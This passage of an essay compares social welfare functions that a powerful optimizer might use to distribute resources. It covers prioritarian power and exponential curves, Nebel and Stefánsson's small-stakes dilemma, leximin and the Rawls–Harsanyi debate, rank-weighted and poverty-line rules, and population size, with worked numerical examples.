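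Now suppose that Ada gains 1 unit of welfare from each unit of the resource and Ben gains only a millionth. This case is the bottomless pit. The power family's formula depends only on the ratio between their rates, which is still a million, so it gives the same division as for the utility monster. Ben takes 99.9 units and reaches a welfare of 0.0001, while Ada has a welfare of 0.1 when she could have had 100. A γ above 1 prevents the utility monster but allows the bottomless pit, while a γ below 1 does the reverse. At γ = 1 each person gets half the resource in both cases, so in the bottomless pit half still goes to Ben, who can barely use it.

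### Where zero lies

The power family also requires a fixed zero point for welfare. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number leaves its rankings unchanged, but adding the same amount to everyone's welfare can reverse them. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) list specifying a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero, among the choices a prioritarian must make before assessing climate policy with an Atkinson function.

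For example, Nagel's two children are at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. At γ = 1, adding logarithms ranks the options by their products, so the suburb ranks higher, 225 to 200. Now suppose someone argues that a life at level 8 contains nothing worth having, so zero belongs there. Every number falls by 8. The city's product becomes 12 × 2 = 24 and the suburb's 17 × 1 = 17, so the city ranks higher, even though the children's lives and the size of every gain and loss are the same as before. A utilitarian's ranking would stay the same, since the shift takes the same amount off both totals.

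The choice of zero point matters most when someone's welfare is close to zero. At γ = 2, a person with welfare 0.01 gets 10,000 times as much weight as a person with welfare 1. If we move the zero point down by one unit, their levels become 1.01 and 2, and the factor drops to about 4. So where we put the zero point, which few people have firm views on, can determine whether a badly off person absorbs most of a society's resources.

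The standard formulas also don't work for people whose welfare is below zero, who have the strongest claim to priority. The square root and the logarithm have no real values there. The formula −1/w does, but it gives a life at −1 a score of +1, which is higher than the score of any life with positive welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson note that a prioritarian who wants only ratios of welfare to matter has to treat negative levels differently from positive ones.

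### The exponential family

The main alternative, the Kolm-Pollak family, avoids the zero-point problem. Its curves have the form g(w) = −e^(−βw), where β (beta) is positive and a larger β gives more priority to the worse off. The family is named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, who discussed it around 1970. Adler and Norheim point out that James Mirrlees also used it for the numerical work in his 1971 article on income taxation, which started the modern theory of optimal taxes.

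Under this family, weight depends on differences in welfare instead of ratios. Someone 10 units worse off than another person gets e^(10β) times that person's weight, whether the two are at 10 and 20 or at −90 and −80. Moving the zero point doesn't change any ranking, and negative welfare needs no special treatment.

The ranking depends instead on the size of the unit. With β = 0.1, the suburb ranks above the city in Nagel's case. If we measure welfare in units half as large, every number doubles, and the city ranks above the suburb unless we also halve β. This problem is easier to manage, because we can state the unit when we choose β.

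*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes axioms for how aversion to inequality changes with scale, which help compare the two families. Under its Increasing Inequality Aversion axiom, if an unequal outcome ranks above an equal one, that ranking must hold when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. Under Decreasing Inequality Aversion, the ranking must hold when everyone's welfare grows in the same proportion. The power family satisfies both axioms because proportional changes in everyone's welfare don't affect its rankings. The exponential family satisfies only the first, so it becomes more averse to inequality as everyone's welfare rises proportionally.

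Every exponential curve has an upper bound, so there is no switch like the one at γ = 1. The division between Ada and Ben follows the same algebra as the bounded welfare functions in the previous section, with β in place of 1/k. If β is small, Ada gets everything when she is moderately more efficient than Ben, but only a tiny share when she is enormously more efficient. Whenever both people receive something, Ada's welfare exceeds Ben's by exactly ln(r)/β, and she needs fewer and fewer resources to keep that lead as r becomes very large.

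The exponential family also gives a different result in the pit case. If Ada's rate is 1 and Ben's is a millionth, Ben gets nothing at β = 0.1, because the slope of the curve at zero welfare is finite and his gains are too small to outweigh Ada's. At β = 0.01, he gets nothing whenever his rate is below about 0.37, which is harsh on someone who benefits a third as much as Ada does.

Because the weight keeps growing as welfare falls, an optimizer with this function would again send nearly everything to one person if that person were badly enough off. With β = 0.01, suppose Ben starts at −1,000 and gains a ten-thousandth of a unit of welfare from each unit of the resource. Ada starts at zero and gains a full unit. Each unit of welfare Ben gains carries about 22,000 times the weight of Ada's first, so he gets all 100 units of the resource. His welfare rises by 0.01, while Ada forgoes a gain of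 100.

### Small inequalities and large ones

Nebel and Stefánsson argue that using judgments about ordinary cases to choose γ or β causes problems, and that the same problems arise for every prioritarian curve, not just these two families. They adapt an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who turns down small gambles in a way that seems reasonable must also turn down large gambles that seem absurd to refuse. Nebel and Stefánsson replace the gambler's possible outcomes with different people's welfare.

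In their example, Bob has welfare w and Ann has 0.9 less. We can either raise Ann to Bob's level or raise Bob by 1. Helping Ann adds only 0.1 less to the total than helping Bob. If a unit is a year of very happy life, the difference is about five weeks. Many people with prioritarian sympathies would help Ann.

Suppose a prioritarian would do so whatever the value of w. Now suppose Ann is 8 units behind Bob, and the prioritarian can either raise her to Bob's level or give Bob a gain of G. Nebel and Stefánsson prove that this prioritarian must help Ann however large G is. Because a prioritarian adds up each person's separate contribution, the result extends to any number of people. This prioritarian must rank a world where everyone has welfare w above one where half the people have 8 less and the other half have a trillion more.

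The derivation is easiest to follow with a slightly stronger preference, for (w, w) over (w − 0.5, w + 1) at every level:

1. At level 100, the preference means that g(101) − g(100) is less than g(100) − g(99.5). Call this second quantity d.
2. At level 101, it means that g(102) − g(101) is less than g(101) − g(100.5).
3. Since g is concave, the half unit from 100.5 to 101 adds at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101. The unit from 101 to 102 therefore adds less than d/2.
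4. By the same reasoning, the next unit adds less than d/4, the one after that less than d/8, and so on. Everything above 100 together adds less than d + d/2 + d/4 + …, which is 2d.
5. Going down from 100, the half unit to 99.5 costs d, and the next half unit costs at least as much because g is steeper there. One person's loss of a single unit therefore outweighs any gain to another.

The fiftieth unit above 100 counts for less than one 560-trillionth as much as the first. Under the original preference, which uses 0.9 instead of 0.5, the weight falls more slowly. Each unit counts for less than nine tenths of the one before, so the total value of the gains is still limited, and a loss of 8 outweighs any gain, however large.

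A natural reply is that priority should fade once people are doing well. If Ann and Bob both have wonderful lives, perhaps we should just help whoever gains more. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore repeat the calculation for a prioritarian who makes the small-stakes judgment only up to level 100. The table shows the largest gain to half the population that their theorem requires this prioritarian to refuse when the other half would lose 8 or 20. The first column shows Ann's small loss, which is weighed against a gain of 1 for Bob.

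| Ann's small loss | Loss of 8, judgment holds at every level | Loss of 8 from level 75, judgment holds up to 100 | Loss of 20 from level 75, judgment holds up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 13 | 101 |
| 0.9 | Any gain | 80 | 902 |
| 0.75 | Any gain | 42,491 | 1.67 million |
| 0.5 | Any gain | 17 billion | 70 trillion |

The limit at 100 removes the infinities but leaves some very large numbers. The row for 0.99 looks harmless, and Nebel and Stefánsson concede that some of these results may seem reasonable. But they can get extreme results again by extending the range. If the judgment with 0.99 holds up to level 3,000, a world where everyone has 500 must rank above one where half have 400 and half have nearly 6 trillion.

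In the power family, a prioritarian with γ = 1 prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.9, w + 1) only if w is below 9, and one with γ = 2 only if w is below 18. Preferring equality in this case at level 50 requires a γ of about 5.6. But at γ = 5.6, one person's fall from 50 to 43 outweighs any gain to another person at 50. In the exponential family, the comparison doesn't depend on the starting level. A prioritarian with β = 0.12 favors Ann in the small case at every level, but a loss of 6 to one person then outweighs any gain to another who starts at the same level.

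### Percentages instead of units

Welfare has no natural unit, so 0.9 may seem small and a trillion large only because of the scale we chose. To address this, Nebel and Stefánsson give a second version of the dilemma that uses only ratios. Suppose a prioritarian for whom only ratios matter prefers two people at some level w to one who is 0.5% worse off and one who is 1% better off. Then at every level, this prioritarian must refuse to let half the population become 2% worse off, no matter how much the other half would gain. A preference at a single level is enough because scale makes no difference.

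If the small loss is 0.95% instead of 0.5%, the loss that outweighs every gain is at most 20%. The results begin to look tolerable to Nebel and Stefánsson only at 0.99%, where a loss must take away almost all of a person's welfare before it outweighs every possible gain.

Refusing to trade a 0.5% loss for a 1% gain requires a γ of about 96. The required γ falls to about 5.3 if the loss is 0.95%, and to slightly more than 1.01 if it is 0.99%. The cases that look tolerable therefore sit just above γ = 1, where the curve becomes bounded above. When γ is 1 or less, some gain is always large enough to make up for a given percentage loss, and we have to accept every small trade of this kind as well as the utility monster.

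Nebel and Stefánsson are uncomfortable even with 0.99%. If two lives are barely worth living, taking away nearly all of one person's welfare changes that life very little, while multiplying the other's welfare by an enormous factor could make it wonderful. It seems wrong to them that avoiding the tiny loss should always matter more than providing the gain.

### Ranking people instead of measuring their levels

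Prioritarians care how well off each person is in absolute terms. Parfit compared this to people high up a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Egalitarians care how each person's level compares with other people's. If the dilemma came from ignoring such comparisons, an egalitarian function could escape it.

Nebel and Stefánsson test the generalized Gini family, which they describe as perhaps the most widely endorsed egalitarian view. Views in this family rank people from best off to worst off, multiply each person's welfare by a weight that depends on their rank, and add the results, with larger weights for the worse off. In a society of two, preferring (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1) only requires the worse-off person's weight to be more than double the other's. With those weights, a loss of L to the worse-off person outweighs a gain of 2L to the better-off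 person, which is not extreme.

Differences in weight compound in larger populations. Suppose 10,000 people are ranked from worst off to best off, and for every two neighbors in the ranking there is some situation in which we would rather they be equal than have one lose 0.9 units and the other gain 1. Each person's weight must then be less than nine tenths of the weight of the next person down, and less than about 10^(−229) of the weight of someone 5,000 places down. The function must therefore rank it as worse for everyone in the worse-off half to lose 2 units, even if everyone in the better-off half would gain 10^229.

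An egalitarian can restrict the judgment to the poorest tenth of the population. With a small loss of 0.9, the function must still rank it as worse for 1,000 people to lose 2 units each while the other 9,000 gain about 10^43. Most egalitarians can't object that such gains would create too much inequality, because they accept, as the Gini family implies, that raising some people while leaving everyone else where they are makes things better, however unequal the result. It would be strange if the same enormous gain became bad once a few people lost 2 units.

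The standard Gini function, with weights 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on from the best off down, avoids these results, but it does so by giving very little weight to small inequalities, except at the top. The tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights 19 and 21, a ratio of more than 0.9. So for any two neighbors in the ranking from the tenth person down, the function's value rises if the worse-off one loses 0.9 and the better-off one gains 1.

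Some egalitarians reject the assumption that we can judge a small trade between two people without looking at everyone else. Nebel and Stefánsson consider one such view, from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which takes average welfare and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. When a society is already very unequal, a small trade between two of its members barely changes the standard deviation. The view can therefore rule out the trade for the sake of equality only if the multiple is very large, and a multiple that large also rules out a change in which half the people lose 1 unit and the other half gain a million. This example doesn't prove that every view of this kind fails, and Nebel and Stefánsson leave open whether a better one exists.

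### The same argument applied to money

Utilitarians might welcome these results, since simply adding up welfare doesn't imply the small-stakes judgments that cause the problem. But many utilitarians explain their opposition to unequal wealth by the diminishing marginal utility of money. This explanation treats utility as a concave function of money, so the theorem applies to it too.

Suppose a utilitarian prefers two people having equal wealth, at any level up to $100,000, to one having $1,000 more and the other $500 less. If diminishing marginal utility is the only reason, this utilitarian must also prefer both having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. Nebel and Stefánsson find it hard to believe that losing $8,000 could lower one person's welfare by more than gaining $17 trillion would raise another's. Someone could object that extra money stops helping beyond some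 point, but the objection works only if that point is not far above $75,000. Nebel and Stefánsson cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that found no such limit in people's evaluations of their lives, at least up to annual incomes well over $120,000.

The previous section's argument for spreading income around holds for large gaps, but with a realistic welfare curve, diminishing returns give a utilitarian almost no reason to accept a smaller total to avoid small gaps. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth and two people start with equal wealth, a utilitarian refuses to take $500 from one to give $1,000 to the other only when each has less than $1,000. Nebel and Stefánsson allow that envy, a sense of injustice or the political effects of wealth may still make small inequalities harmful.

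### Which judgment to give up

Nebel and Stefánsson do not claim to have refuted prioritarianism. They say we can look for another kind of theory, accept extreme priority when stakes are large, or stop objecting to small inequalities. They hope for the first option but are somewhat pessimistic about finding such a theory.

The extreme results are easier to accept for someone who thinks that the moral value of each life has an upper limit. Nebel and Stefánsson credit Adler with emphasizing that the members of the Atkinson family with the worst results all have such a limit. Even an unlimited gain in welfare then adds only a finite amount of moral value, so a large enough loss can outweigh it. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that it seems extreme for so small a loss to be enough, such as 2% of someone's welfare, and that the limit itself is not what bothers them. They also doubt that the position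 is stable, since someone who accepts priority this strong has little reason left to call leximin too extreme.

A prioritarian could instead make the curve straight above some level at which people have enough. Roger Crisp's sufficientarian view treats benefits above such a threshold in a utilitarian way, and Nebel and Stefánsson model one version with a curve that follows the square root up to welfare 16 and is straight after that. This limits how far the small-stakes judgment extends, but the straight part has no upper bound and no diminishing weight. If we divide 100 units between Ada and Ben with r = 9, Ben's share falls from 10 under the square root to 0.2 under this curve, so Ada, the utility monster, gets even more.

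Either judgment may be unreliable. People may be unable to grasp a gain of a trillion units, or they may dislike small inequalities only because they are used to large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson accept that both explanations may be partly right. But if nobody can trust their judgments about such trades, a prioritarian has no basis for choosing a particular degree of priority, and Parfit's advice to use our judgment can't supply one for an optimizer.

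In a talk titled *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefánsson reverses the argument. A prioritarian who accepts inequality when it brings huge gains has to give up what seems like moderate aversion to inequality when the gains are small. For someone choosing a function for a powerful agent, giving up that moderate aversion looks like the better choice. In each small trade that seems wrong, Ann loses less than one unit more than she should, whereas extreme priority at large stakes could mean giving up almost everything that half a population might have had.

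An agent that accepts one small trade may go on to accept many, but a concave curve stops the sequence by itself. Suppose Ann and Bob start at 50 each, γ = 1, and the agent can take 0.9 from Ann for every 1 it gives to Bob. As Ann falls, her losses count for more, and the agent stops when she has 47.5 and Bob has about 52.8. With the plain sum, it would continue until Ann had nothing and Bob had about 105.6. A moderate γ therefore allows small inequalities that many prioritarians would reject, but it prevents a long series of them from leaving one person with nothing.

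## Decide whether the worst off should always come first

A planner who uses leximin only needs to know who is worse off than whom. The planner does not have to choose a γ or a β, or judge how large a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Leximin removes the utility monster but creates the bottomless pit, and each rule between leximin and a plain sum has its own weakness.

### Three people and three policies

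Suppose three policies would give Ada, Ben and Cal these levels of welfare:

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Cal | Sorted from worst off to best off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 30 | 4, 9, 30 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 10 | 4, 10, 12 |
| C | 3 | 500 | 500 | 3, 500, 500 |

Leximin ranks Policy C last because its worst-off person has only 3. Policies A and B tie at 4, and B wins on the next position, 10 to 9. It makes no difference that the worst-off person is Ada under A and Ben under B. The totals for A, B and C are 43, 26 and 1,003, so a utilitarian would rank the policies in the opposite order.

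The idea of putting the worst off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their talents or social position. He argued that they would accept the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they improve the position of the least advantaged. Economists usually turn this into maximin, which ranks (4, 4, 4) level with (4, 500, 500). In *Prioritarian Welfare Functions* (2005), Lumer credits Sen with inventing leximin in 1970 to correct this defect. Rawls cited Sen's version but went back to maximin because he expected the two rules to agree in practice.

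Leximin has no utility monster as long as the same people exist in every option. Suppose Ada turns each unit of a resource into a million units of welfare and Ben turns each into one. With 100 units of the resource to divide, leximin gives Ada about 0.0001 units and Ben the rest, which brings both to a welfare of almost 100. If Ada were more efficient, she would receive even less, because she would need less to match Ben's welfare. No gain to her can justify leaving Ben worse off than she is.

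### From two people to a whole society

The case for leximin can start from a principle about just two people, known as Hammond equity after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose outcomes x and y differ only for Ada and Ben. Ada is worse off than Ben in both, she does better in x, and he does better in y. In symbols,

y(Ada) < x(Ada) < x(Ben) < y(Ben).

Hammond equity then ranks x above y. For example, it ranks (2, 3) above (1, 100), although Ben's 97 units buy Ada only one.

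The principle leads to leximin when we add three conditions that most theories of distribution satisfy. Strong Pareto requires that an outcome rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity requires that swapping people's positions make no difference to the ranking. Independence requires that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on people's welfare in those two. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use an argument of Hammond's to prove that leximin is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the principle and these three conditions.

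A short chain shows how a rule about two people grows into a rule about everyone. Start with Ada at 1 and both Ben and Cal at 100:

1. Hammond equity ranks (1.3, 40, 100) above (1, 100, 100), since only Ada and Ben are in conflict.
2. It ranks (1.6, 40, 40) above (1.3, 40, 100), since only Ada and Cal are in conflict.
3. Strong Pareto ranks (2, 50, 50) above (1.6, 40, 40), since everyone gains.
4. By transitivity, (2, 50, 50) ranks above (1, 100, 100).

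Ada's gain of one unit has now outweighed two losses of 50. With a million people in Ben's position, we could divide her gain into a million smaller steps and reach the same result. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows more generally that, under similar conditions, anyone who follows leximin in every conflict between two people must follow it for the whole society.

Another argument for leximin assumes that a planner can tell who is better off than whom but can't compare the sizes of their gains and losses. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the planner must also ignore the welfare levels of people whom a choice doesn't affect, only two rules remain, leximin and its opposite, leximax, which always favors the best off. A planner who can compare gains but not levels must use the plain sum of welfare. The argument therefore supports leximin only for a planner who can't compare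 gains, and d'Aspremont and Gevers suspect that a planner who can make one kind of comparison can make the other with little extra effort.

They also describe Hammond equity as an extremist notion of fairness and compare leximin to a dictatorship. Leximin always chooses the option that is better for the lowest position the choice affects, whoever occupies it.

### The bottomless pit

Now suppose Ada gains 1 unit of welfare from each unit of the resource and Ben gains 0.001. With 100 units to divide, leximin equalizes their welfare by giving Ben about 99.9 units and Ada about 0.1, so both end up with a welfare of about 0.1. If Ada had received all 100 units, her welfare would have been 100 and Ben's would have stayed at zero.

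A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. If Ben starts 10 units of welfare behind Ada, he gets the first 10,000 units of any budget and 99.9% of whatever is left. A larger population can reduce Ben's share, but it doesn't solve the problem either. If a million other people are as efficient as Ada and everyone starts at zero, Ben gets only about 0.1% of the resource. But if he gains only a billionth of a unit of welfare from each unit of resource, he gets 99.9%.

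The result also changes abruptly when Ben's possible gain falls to zero. If he can't gain anything, he stays at zero under every division, and leximin gives all 100 units to Ada. If he can gain any amount, however small, nearly everything goes to him. An optimizer that follows leximin would therefore have to distinguish a treatment with no effect from one with a barely detectable effect, and almost the whole budget could depend on the difference.

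The result doesn't depend on Ben's inefficiency, because leximin ignores how many people lose. It ranks an outcome higher if one person rises from 1 to 1.001 while a billion people fall from 100 to 2. In the power family, a prioritarian with γ = 9 would accept this trade if only one person lost, but would need a γ of about 36 to accept it if a billion did. For any finite γ, a prioritarian would reject the trade if enough people lost.

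### Arrow, Harsanyi and Rawls's replies

Arrow's example of costly medical procedures is this kind of case. Arrow reports that Rawls replied to the objection by saying such conflicts won't occur in practice, because societies are "close-knit." Rawls argued that when the prospects of the better off rise, those of the worst off rise too, since higher rewards pay for training and encourage better work. Arrow thinks this is plainly false, because a government can help the rich and hurt the poor by cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He adds that if everyone's welfare did rise together, there would be nothing to argue about, since maximin and the plain sum would lead to the same policies.

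*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) attacks both the principle and Rawls's argument for it. Harsanyi, an economist, had used the idea of choosing without knowing one's own position years before Rawls. He held that people in that situation should maximize their expected welfare, so if each had an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose the society with the highest average welfare. He thought it irrational to focus on the worst possibility. A New Yorker who followed maximin would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious, badly paid one at home because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was.

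Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, sharply distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and defended the first independently of the second. This is a reasonable answer to the Chicago example, because someone can accept ordinary risks to their own life and still think that the worst off have first claim on society's resources.

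It does not answer Harsanyi's cases about distribution. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. In another case, a society could use its surplus to teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or to give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would bring only trivial improvements. Under the difference principle, the society should fund the training. It should still fund a slight improvement for one such person even if many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

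Rawls had defended implications like these by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answered that giving scarce medicine to someone who needs it more doesn't use the other patient as a means. He added that if refusing one person a small benefit counted as using them, refusing the other a large benefit would be worse.

In his 1974 paper, Rawls gave a different reply to the counterexamples. Maximin, he wrote, "is a macro not a micro principle." He meant that it governs a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system, not how a doctor treats patients or a university treats its students. Harsanyi thought scale was irrelevant to the examples, because a country also has to decide whether its health system should favor the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of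 thousands of people. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before the basic principles of morality change, and why.

Rawls's restriction of maximin to institutions makes more sense given that, as Lumer points out, he applied it to income and social position, not to welfare. A patient who gets little out of medical care isn't among the worst off in that sense unless they are also poor or powerless, so the bottomless-pit problem mostly disappears. The drawback is that Sen's disabled person, who gets less welfare from the same income, would have no extra claim either. If an agent applies leximin to welfare, restricting it to institutions does little good, especially if the agent is powerful enough to set a whole society's policies.

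Harsanyi still thought maximin could be a useful approximation in practical work, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons of people's welfare. If a study using maximin found that the top income tax rate should be 50%, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was at most 50%, and probably a little lower.

### Weighting people by rank

The rank-weighted sums of the generalized Gini family are less extreme than leximin, since better-off people still count. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends them as an alternative to ordinary prioritarianism. She holds that a person's good counts for more when they are worse off than others, though inequality isn't bad in itself. She compares this to judging a chain mainly by its weaker links. Each link's strength doesn't depend on the others, but a weak link contributes more to the strength of the whole.

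In her example, three people have welfare 100, 200 and 300, and their weights are 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off. The weighted sum is 500 + 600 + 300 = 1,400. If all three had 200, the weighted sum would be 1,800, so the equal distribution ranks higher even though total welfare is 600 in both cases. For larger populations, she gives the best-off fraction p of the population an importance I(p), which grows faster than p does. The weights in her example match I(p) = p², so the top third has an importance of 1/9 and the top two thirds 4/9. Maximin is the limiting case in which every group smaller than the whole population has an importance of zero.

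With two people and I(p) = p², the worse-off person gets three times the weight of the other. Suppose Ada is r times as efficient as Ben. If r is less than 3, the best division makes them equally well off, and if r is more than 3, Ada gets everything. While she is ahead, each unit adds r to the weighted sum if it goes to her and 3 if it goes to Ben, and neither number changes as the resources accumulate. Rank weights don't make value concave in each person's welfare, so they lead to the same corner solution as the plain sum, but only when Ada's advantage is larger. In a society of n people who are all equally efficient except for Ada, the same weights give her everything once she is more than n + 1 times as efficient as the others, which is about a million times in a society of a million.

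These weights handle the pit better. If Ben gains 0.001 per unit, a unit given to him still counts for far less than one given to Ada, even with his weight tripled, so she gets all 100 units. But he would also get nothing if he gained 0.3 per unit, which is harsh for someone who benefits almost a third as much as Ada.

Buchak's view also violates separability, so the right choice can depend on people whom it doesn't affect. Suppose Ada has 100 and Ben has 200, and we can raise Ada by 10 by lowering Ben by 20. If Cal has 300, Ada's weight is 5 and Ben's is 3, so the change makes things worse, because Ada's gain counts for 50 and Ben's loss for 60. If Cal has 50 instead, Ada's weight falls to 3 and Ben's to 1, so the change makes things better, because the gain counts for 30 and the loss for 20. An agent using this function would need to know the welfare of everyone who counts, including people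 it can't help or harm.

### Priority below a threshold

We could instead put the worst off first only until they have enough. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe a family of such rules in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Each rule sets a poverty line and measures a poor person's shortfall as the difference between the transformed line and their transformed welfare. If the line is at 4 and the transformation is the square root, a person at welfare 1 has a shortfall of √4 − √1 = 1. The outcome with the smaller total shortfall ranks higher, and an ordinary prioritarian sum breaks ties.

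With two people and 100 units, the three rules give Ben very different shares:

| Rule | Utility monster: Ada gains 1,000,000 per unit, Ben 1 | Bottomless pit: Ada gains 1 per unit, Ben 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Almost 100 | 99.9 |
| Rank weights of 3 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poverty line at 4, square root | 4 | 96 |

The poverty line guarantees Ben a minimum in the monster case. In the pit case, it protects Ada only up to the line. She gets the 4 units that lift her out of poverty, and the other 96 go to Ben, whose welfare rises to just 0.096. He needs 4,000 units to reach the line, so a large enough budget would lift him there with units left over. But for any given budget, if Ben is hard enough to help, he will take everything beyond Ada's 4 units.

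The rule also changes abruptly at the line. Suppose someone at 3.9 could gain 0.001. That gain outweighs a fall from 100 to 4 for each of a million people, because none of them drops below the line. If the person is at 4.1 instead, the same gain counts for less than a loss of 0.01 to a single person at 100. Few people would claim to know where the line belongs precisely enough to justify such a large difference. Lumer similarly objects to theories that give priority to basic needs, because any point at which the extra concern stops seems arbitrary.

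### When small losses may not add up

Fleurbaey and colleagues arrived at these rules while looking for something between leximin and prioritarian sums. They find leximin implausible, but they object that a prioritarian sum lets trivial benefits to enough rich people outweigh a large benefit to someone in abject poverty. If the sum adds up the square roots of people's welfare, for example, raising one person from 0 to 1 adds 1, and taking 0.01 from each of about 2,000 people at welfare 100 subtracts about 1. They cite a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks we should spare one person an hour of extremely painful electric shocks even if that makes several million people miss 15 minutes of a World Cup broadcast.

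They ask whether a ranking could satisfy four modest conditions:

- **Non-aggregative priority:** for some level of poverty and some level of affluence, any gain to a worst-off person who stays poor outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off people who stay affluent, no matter how many of them there are.
- **Minimal aggregation:** in a large enough population, a small enough loss to one person and large enough gains to everyone else make things better.
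- **Replication invariance:** replacing each person with the same number of copies doesn't change how two outcomes compare.
- **Acyclicity:** a chain of improvements never leads back to an outcome that is better than the last one.

No ranking satisfies all four. In the illustration, 100 people have nothing and 400 have 200 each. Suppose that under non-aggregative priority we may raise one poor person from 0 to 3 by lowering each rich person by 1. After we do this once for each poor person, the poor have 3 each and the rich have 100 each. Every step was an improvement, so by acyclicity the starting point can't be better than the end.

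Suppose that, under minimal aggregation, the five-person outcome (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), since one person loses 3 and four people gain 100 each. If we copy everyone 100 times, the better outcome becomes the start of the longer sequence and the worse one becomes its end. By replication invariance, the start is then better than the end, which contradicts the previous result. The proof works for any numbers that fit the conditions. Each loss to the rich was trivial compared with one poor person's gain, but every rich person bore that loss 100 times.

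Every theory therefore has to give up at least one condition:

| Theory | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Leximin | Minimal aggregation |
| Plain and prioritarian sums | Non-aggregative priority |
| Poverty-line rules | Minimal aggregation, when the gainers are above the line |
| Rank weights that double with each step down | Replication invariance |
| Comparing the largest individual complaints | Acyclicity |

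The doubling weights are 1 for the best off, 2 for the next, then 4, 8 and so on. With these weights, (3, 10) scores 16 and (5, 5) scores 15. If we copy everyone once, the ranking reverses, because (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66 and (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75. Priority for the worst off therefore grows with the size of the population. Among 500 people, the worst-off person's weight is about 10^150 times the best-off person's, so a gain of one unit for the worst off outweighs any realistic loss to the best off that leaves them the best off.

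The complaint model, which comes from Nagel and Scanlon, compares two outcomes by asking how much each person would lose, in prioritarian terms, by getting the outcome that is worse for them. The outcome with the smaller maximum complaint is better. A rich person's complaint can decide the comparison if it is large enough, but many small complaints never add up to a large one. If the prioritarian function is the square root, however, the model ranks (1, 1, 15) above (1, 0, 17), (1, 0, 17) above (0, 0, 25), and (0, 0, 25) above (1, 1, 15). An optimizer choosing among these three would find no best option, and one that kept switching to a better outcome would never stop.

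Measuring complaints against the best that each person could get from any available option removes the cycle, but then an option that isn't chosen can change the decision. Suppose there are four poor people and one rich person, and the options are (0, 0, 0, 0, 25), (1, 1, 0, 0, 16) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 15.5). The model selects the middle option, because in the last one the rich person's complaint, √25 − √15.5, is slightly more than 1. If we remove the first option, the rich person's complaint shrinks to about 0.06 and the model selects the last one. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne disagree about whether an option chosen from a larger set must remain acceptable in a smaller set that contains it. Two of them think it must, and the third rejects the requirement.

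An agent that gives every outcome a fixed number can't have cycles or choices that shift with the menu, so it can't use the complaint models. Replication invariance is also hard to give up, since a distribution doesn't obviously call for more priority just because it includes more people. The remaining choice is mostly between two kinds of sacrifice. Leximin can take nearly everything from everyone else to give the worst-off person a gain too small to notice, while a prioritarian sum can pass over a destitute person to give very small benefits to a large number of rich people. The sum looks less dangerous for a powerful optimizer, because the gains it favors at least have to add up to something large.

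## Test the function when the number of people can change

In every case so far, the agent divided resources among people who would exist anyway. A powerful optimizer could also decide how many people to create, so its value function would have to rank populations of different sizes. Philosophers call such a ranking a population axiology, and it needs a fixed zero point for welfare. A life at zero is no better or worse for the person living it than never existing, and a life slightly above zero is barely worth living.

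### Dividing a thousand units

Suppose an optimizer has 1,000 units of a resource. Each life takes 1 unit to sustain, and each unit beyond that gives its recipient 1 unit of welfare. If the optimizer creates n people and treats them equally, each of them has welfare

w = 1000/n − 1.

Total welfare is nw = 1000 − n, because each person's upkeep takes one unit. An optimizer that maximizes this plain sum therefore creates a single person with welfare 999.

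Now suppose the optimizer raises each person's welfare to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding. This is the power family again, with p = 1 − γ, so a smaller p gives more priority to the worse off. Since n = 1000/(1 + w), the value of a population is 1000w^p/(1 + w). This is highest when p(1 + w) = w, which gives

w = p/(1 − p) and n = 1000(1 − p).

| p | γ | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
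|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.11 | 100 |

As the value function becomes more concave, the optimum shifts from one person with enormous welfare to many people with less welfare each. The curve is steepest near zero, so a little welfare counts for more in a new life than in one already going well. The optimizer stops adding people only because each one needs some of the resource to stay alive. At p = 0.1, it uses nine tenths of the resource to keep people alive.

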